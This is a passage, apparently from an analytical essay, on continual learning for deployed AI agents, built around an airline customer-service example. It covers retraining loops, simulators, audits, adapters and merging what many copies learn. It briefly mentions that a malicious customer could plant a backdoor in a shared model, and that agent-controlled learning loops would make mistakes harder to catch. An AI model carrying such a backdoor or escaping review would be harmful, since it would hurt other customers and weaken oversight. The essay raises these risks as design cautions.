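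| An unwritten skill | Very little | Partly, through planning tools | Yes, if the agent can practise | A score for the outcome in a realistic simulation |

Facts are the easiest to supply. If the office moves, someone can edit a line of text, whereas a retrained model might keep giving the old address until the next update. The review-and-retrain loop is best suited to habits, and *TRACE*'s results on checking conditions are direct evidence that a model can learn them this way.

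Judgement is harder because the employee may not be able to explain it. She learned it from a supervisor's raised eyebrow or a colleague's remark. Notes can store past decisions, and the agent can compare a new case with them. Retraining could go further through self-distillation, which Patel favours for this purpose. A whole work session would replace the worked example. This needs no verifier, but it assumes that the model drew the right lessons during the session.

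The agent also has far more experience to learn from. At 40 conversations a day, the employee handles about 5,200 in six months. The airline's agent handles 2,000 a day, or about 364,000 over the same period. If every conversation came with equally good feedback, the agent could learn one-seventieth as much from each and still keep up. But supervisors can't comment on 2,000 conversations a day. If they reviewed 20 a day, the agent would have about 3,600 reviewed cases after six months. That may be enough, since Anthropic's automated researchers got good results from about 2,400 training examples, though for broad behaviour rather than one firm's judgement. Patel's editor lacks this advantage, because a single podcast produces few episodes and only a few people react to each draft.

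The agent needs practice at storm rebooking, so the airline could build a simulator from records of past storms and score the agent on how many passengers arrive, how late they are and how much the rebooking costs. Patel calls a more ambitious version "dreaming", in which the model builds its own simulation of the job and trains in it. (Anthropic's feature of the same name only writes notes.) His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had two hours of play. It plays dozens of imagined steps for every real one. An Atari game is much easier to simulate than an airport full of stranded passengers, and Patel calls the idea speculative. If the simulator wrongly assumes that passengers accept any seat offered, the agent will learn to rebook families in ways that leave their members in different cities.

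Many skills are also too small to justify a training run. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has a hundred other such tasks. Automating the training doesn't fully resolve this objection. One run by an agent in *PostTrainBench* cost at most about $35, but the airline also spends $1,000 on testing and $400 on approval. A skill worth $2 a day would take about two years to repay the total. The loop is therefore best suited to lessons common to many conversations, and notes will have to cover most of the rest.

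A commenter on the essay suggests judging the whole collection of agents instead of a single one. Tens of thousands of copies could gather experience while the collective looked for weaknesses, built practice environments and retrained the shared model. The collective might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a new job faster. The commenter admits an exception for skills such as winning a war, because the copies can't each be sent into a different war to gain experience. Patel's biologist is a smaller exception, since few people need to read slides prepared exactly as her laboratory prepares them.

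Patel's own picture of late 2027 looks much like a scheduled loop. An agent works with someone for a week, the person gives a thumbs up or down, and if it's a thumbs up, the developer distils the week's lessons into the base model. *AI 2027* similarly describes weekly and then daily fine-tuning before anything more elegant. The main disagreement with Patel is therefore about whether training can extract the right lesson from so little feedback, rather than about the schedule. A weekly thumbs up is weak feedback. In Kongsilp's experiments, for example, customers thanked the agent for changes that broke the rules.

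In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that a model has to update continuously because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They also call forgetting "totally curable" with Sutton's methods, which is much more confident than the experiments on language models justify. For the airline, a monthly schedule is a problem only when something changes within the month and a note can't cover it. Fare rules change that quickly, but a note can cover them, and the habit of checking the rules hardly changes.

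### A fixed loop around a changing model

In the position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that loops designed by people stop working well as the tasks and the model change. A method that suited the old tasks may not suit the new ones, and a method that helped a weak model may do little for a strong one. They propose that the agent itself assess its abilities, plan what and how to learn, and revise the plan as it goes.

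The second problem is easy to see in GRPO. If the airline's agent succeeds at half its attempts on a practice task, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts have identical scores. Once it succeeds 90% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 43% of groups (0.9⁸), and the agent learns nothing from those groups. The airline can fix this by generating harder tasks, which doesn't require the agent to understand how it learns.

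Verification is harder. Liu and van der Schaar cite research in which self-improvement stalled as models became better at solving problems than at judging their own solutions. This affects loops that use a language model as the judge. A check of the booking database doesn't become less reliable as the agent improves, but it covers only part of the job.

Their best example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and chooses which skills to learn next. It did better than versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by an expert. But its learning method stayed fixed, so the result is better evidence for letting an agent choose its lessons than for letting it redesign the loop. *RSIFlow*'s reviewer already has some of this freedom, since it chooses between kinds of change and keeps notes on what worked. Giving the agent control of the whole loop would also make its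 mistakes harder to catch. An airline would do better to have people reconsider the method every few months.

### Gaps that no test shows

A loop can close only the gaps that appear in its tests, audits or complaints. The new employee has more ways to discover a mistake, because a colleague may overhear her, a pilot may complain in the canteen, or she may feel unsure and ask.

Random audits help find common faults. If the airline checks 200 conversations a month, a fault that affects 1% of conversations has an 87% chance of turning up, while one that affects one in a thousand has an 18% chance. Poor handling of storms may not turn up at all, because storms are rare and the audit could easily fall in a calm month.

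The airline can add channels like the employee's. The agent could flag cases where it was unsure, staff could record anything odd in their own words, and experienced employees could independently handle a few of the same requests. People also work for years with faults nobody mentions to them, so the agent shouldn't be compared with a perfect employee. But someone has to read what each new channel collects, and the agent won't flag mistakes it makes confidently.

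### Longer and harder tasks

Another objection is that more training lets a model do somewhat harder tasks but doesn't change how quickly its performance drops as tasks get harder still. People's performance seems to drop more gradually. Given more time, they often get past a step they couldn't do at first, because they learn during the task.

A simple model shows why this matters. If an agent has a constant chance $e$ of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

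$$P(n) = (1-e)^n$$

If retraining halves $e$, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it roughly doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138 if $e$ starts at 1%. The agent's chance of success still falls exponentially with task length. A beginner who learns as she works might instead start with a 10% chance of a fatal mistake, which falls to 10% divided by $k$ at step $k$.

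| Steps | 1% risk at every step | After training, 0.5% risk | Starts at 10% and learns during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 47% |

The beginner does worst on short tasks but far better on long ones. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes are often recoverable, but the example shows why a higher score on short tests needn't mean that an agent can do a long job.

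Training might still change the curve if it teaches the agent to notice mistakes and recover from them. Dong and colleagues attempt something close to this by resuming from just before the first mistake. It is also unclear whether continual learning explains the difference between people and models here. People could instead be learning more from each example, an ability that would help a model within one session even if it forgot everything afterwards. An operator can check whether retraining changes the curve by plotting success against task length before and after, instead of comparing a single average. This objection matters little for the airline, where most conversations take a few dozen steps at most, but it matters much more for a months-long project.

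### One shared model or one for each customer

If every customer's model learns that customer's job, the developer has to run thousands of different models. Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that this is expensive because a processor works efficiently only when many users share the same weights. For a model like DeepSeek V3, he puts the ideal at more than 2,400 simultaneous responses, and he estimates that one user with a private copy might get less than a hundredth as much from the same hardware. The airline's 2,000 daily conversations, at ten minutes each and spread evenly, come to about 14 at a time, so a private full copy would be very inefficient.

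Adapters avoid most of this cost because many customers can share one base model. Patel's calculation applies only if learning a company's knowledge requires changing the full weights. *TRACE* made large gains with adapters for four capability gaps, so an airline probably doesn't need its own full copy of the model. It is less certain that an adapter could hold everything an employee learns in six months.

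Separate adapters also make privacy easier to manage. If a passenger's details end up in the airline's adapter, the airline can delete the adapter and retrain it without those records. In a shared model, the details might surface in another company's conversation, and removing them would mean retraining everyone's model. A malicious customer could also use its sessions to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, that would affect everyone using the shared model.

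Operators may come under pressure to let developers train on their sessions. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to companies that agree, and perhaps to withhold the best models from companies that refuse. He also expects switching developers to become harder, since it would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one. An airline can reduce this dependence by keeping its own trajectories, practice environments and tests, so that it can retrain another developer's model.

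Testing gets harder when each customer has a separate version of the model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk at a research conference, points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, fixed base model. A developer that updated separate models for 1,000 customers every month, and tested each new version on 1,500 tasks, would have to run 1.5 million tests a month. A shared model needs only one set of tests, but a fault the tests miss reaches all 1,000 customers at once. Patel thinks it would be unwise to lock in safety regulation now, partly because most proposals assume that training ends before deployment begins. If governments do want to evaluate developers, he says, monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a single check before deployment. Such inspections would come too late to stop a bad update, so a developer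 would still need to check each update itself before releasing it.

### Merging what the copies learn

A developer might combine the lessons of many agents, whereas a person can't copy a colleague's experience. Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with suggesting that specialised agents could do their jobs and then send what they learned to a central model, which would learn from all of them in batches.

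The benefit is largest for rare events. A problem that comes up once in 100,000 conversations reaches the airline's agent about every 50 days. Across 1,000 companies of the same size, it comes up 20 times a day, often enough to train on. The benefit is small for common problems, because each company has already seen them. Patel made a similar point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* when he doubted that the millionth AI consultant would learn much that the others had missed. By August 2026 he expected deployment to give the leading developer a growing advantage. Both views could be right if the lessons that all customers share run out quickly, while the lessons specific to each customer keep that customer from leaving.

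Combining the weights directly looks unpromising so far. When Kang and colleagues merged four adapters, the agent did slightly worse than with the best single adapter, even though all four were for the same customer-service benchmark. Patel acknowledges that pooling separately trained versions may be harder than updating one of them, but expects someone to solve the problem eventually. A more practical method is to pool the training material and train once, if the customers agree to share it.

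Some lessons shouldn't be merged. If one airline forbids changes to basic economy tickets and another allows them for a fee, a model trained on both sets of conversations may apply the wrong rule. Both airlines need an agent that looks up the fare before it acts, so the developer could train the shared model to do this and leave the rules in each airline's notes.
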